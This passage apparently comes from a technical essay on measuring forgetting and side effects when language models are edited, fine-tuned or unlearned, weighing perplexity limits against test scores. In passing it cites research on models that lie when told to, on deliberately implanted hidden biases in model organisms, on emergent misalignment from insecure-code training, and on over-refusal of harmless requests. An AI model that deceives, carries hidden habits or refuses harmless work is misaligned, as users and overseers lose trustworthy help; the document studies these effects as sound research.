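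By this standard, a typical limit on average perplexity is loose. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited models to stop them from lying when told to. They accepted an edit only if perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed below 1.15 times the original's, which allows loss to rise by 0.14 nats per token. In a set of equally long assistant answers, 14% could go from 1.0 to 2.0 nats per token under the same limit if the rest stayed the same. They also sensibly set limits on behaviour, such as a drop of less than 5 points in honest answers to prompts that asked for honesty.

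### When better answers raise the loss

The loss can rise even though the assistant has improved. For example, an assistant trained further on human preferences might learn to answer at once instead of starting with a polite introduction. It then assigns a lower probability to reference answers that begin with such an introduction, so the loss on them rises, even if users prefer the new style.

In the closest measured case, Cao, Valiant and Liang found that instruction tuning raised models' loss on human text, although tuning also makes long answers more coherent. No one seems to have published a measurement of a preference-trained model that writes better answers but has a higher loss on Alpaca-GPT4 or OASST1, so the size of the effect on those datasets is unknown.

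Test scores can produce similar false alarms. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) weakened the effect of instruction tuning in 18 models. A less tuned version always scored best on tests with worked examples in the prompt, but weaker tuning lowered the models' AlpacaEval win rates. A team that relied on the tests with worked examples would have wrongly concluded that full instruction tuning had damaged the models. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes another false alarm, in which a model that has started to write longer answers appears to have lost ability because the test cuts answers off at a fixed length.

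The loss check is better suited to compression and small edits, which should leave ordinary answers unchanged, than to preference training, which is meant to change them. When the loss rises, it helps to check which tokens it rose on. A rise on opening words and formatting suggests a new style, while a rise on names, numbers and code more likely means lost knowledge or skill.

### Measures of forgetting in 2026

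In *Replay on Demand* (September 2026), Thede, Chen and colleagues trained models further on legal or German text, mixed with general text to preserve older abilities. They reported forgetting both as a rise in loss and as a drop in test scores. Their method favours the general examples whose loss has risen most since training began.

For a Nemotron model trained on legal text, this method worked better than using a fixed share of 10% general text. At the same level of progress on legal text, it reduced the rise in general loss from 0.125 to 0.071 and the drop in test scores from 6.7 to 4.9 points. It was better by both measures, but the improvement was 43% by loss and 27% by test scores.

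The two measures agreed less well for Qwen3.5. Its pretraining data is not public, so the researchers used Nemotron's data instead. They think loss on that data is a poorer guide to Qwen's abilities. Alpaca-GPT4 would have a similar weakness as a check on a current assistant, because its answers come from a 2023 model.

Other researchers deliberately give models hidden biases or odd habits to test methods for detecting them. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) proposed checking such models with MMLU for knowledge and MT-Bench for chat quality. None of the 11 earlier studies they list had fully reported general chat ability. In one pair of models, both showed the implanted habit about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally. They also proposed testing whether a judge model can tell the altered model's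 reasoning from the original's. Unlike a rise in loss, this test helps distinguish a change in style from a drop in ability.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (November 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. They measured forgetting as the change in average accuracy over nine groups of tests, including programming, IFEval and refusal of harmful requests. A recipe with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than a more aggressive one, but 9.27 points higher on the older abilities. The tool test has only 97 examples, so the 1.03-point difference is about one example. The researchers recommend choosing the recipe with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in older abilities, or the one with the largest gain within a fixed limit on forgetting.

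Averaging over nine groups can also hide a failure. If IFEval fell by 18 points, as it could after many epochs on narrow data, and the other eight groups' scores stayed the same, the average would fall by only 2 points.

Tests of ability can miss changes in behaviour. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code changed how models behaved when they played assigned characters, but MMLU accuracy did not fall detectably in any of four model families. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a broader set of 11 measures of side effects, including a judge's ratings of fluency and relevance on AlpacaEval prompts and the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

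Small tests are noisy as well. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), accuracy on 164 programming problems fell from 45.1% to 41.5%, a drop of only 0.67 standard errors. As with loss, it helps to compare the two models item by item. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) separately counts the questions that a model answered correctly before an update and incorrectly afterwards. If an update breaks 10 answers and fixes 10 others, accuracy stays the same, but users who depended on the first 10 now get wrong answers.
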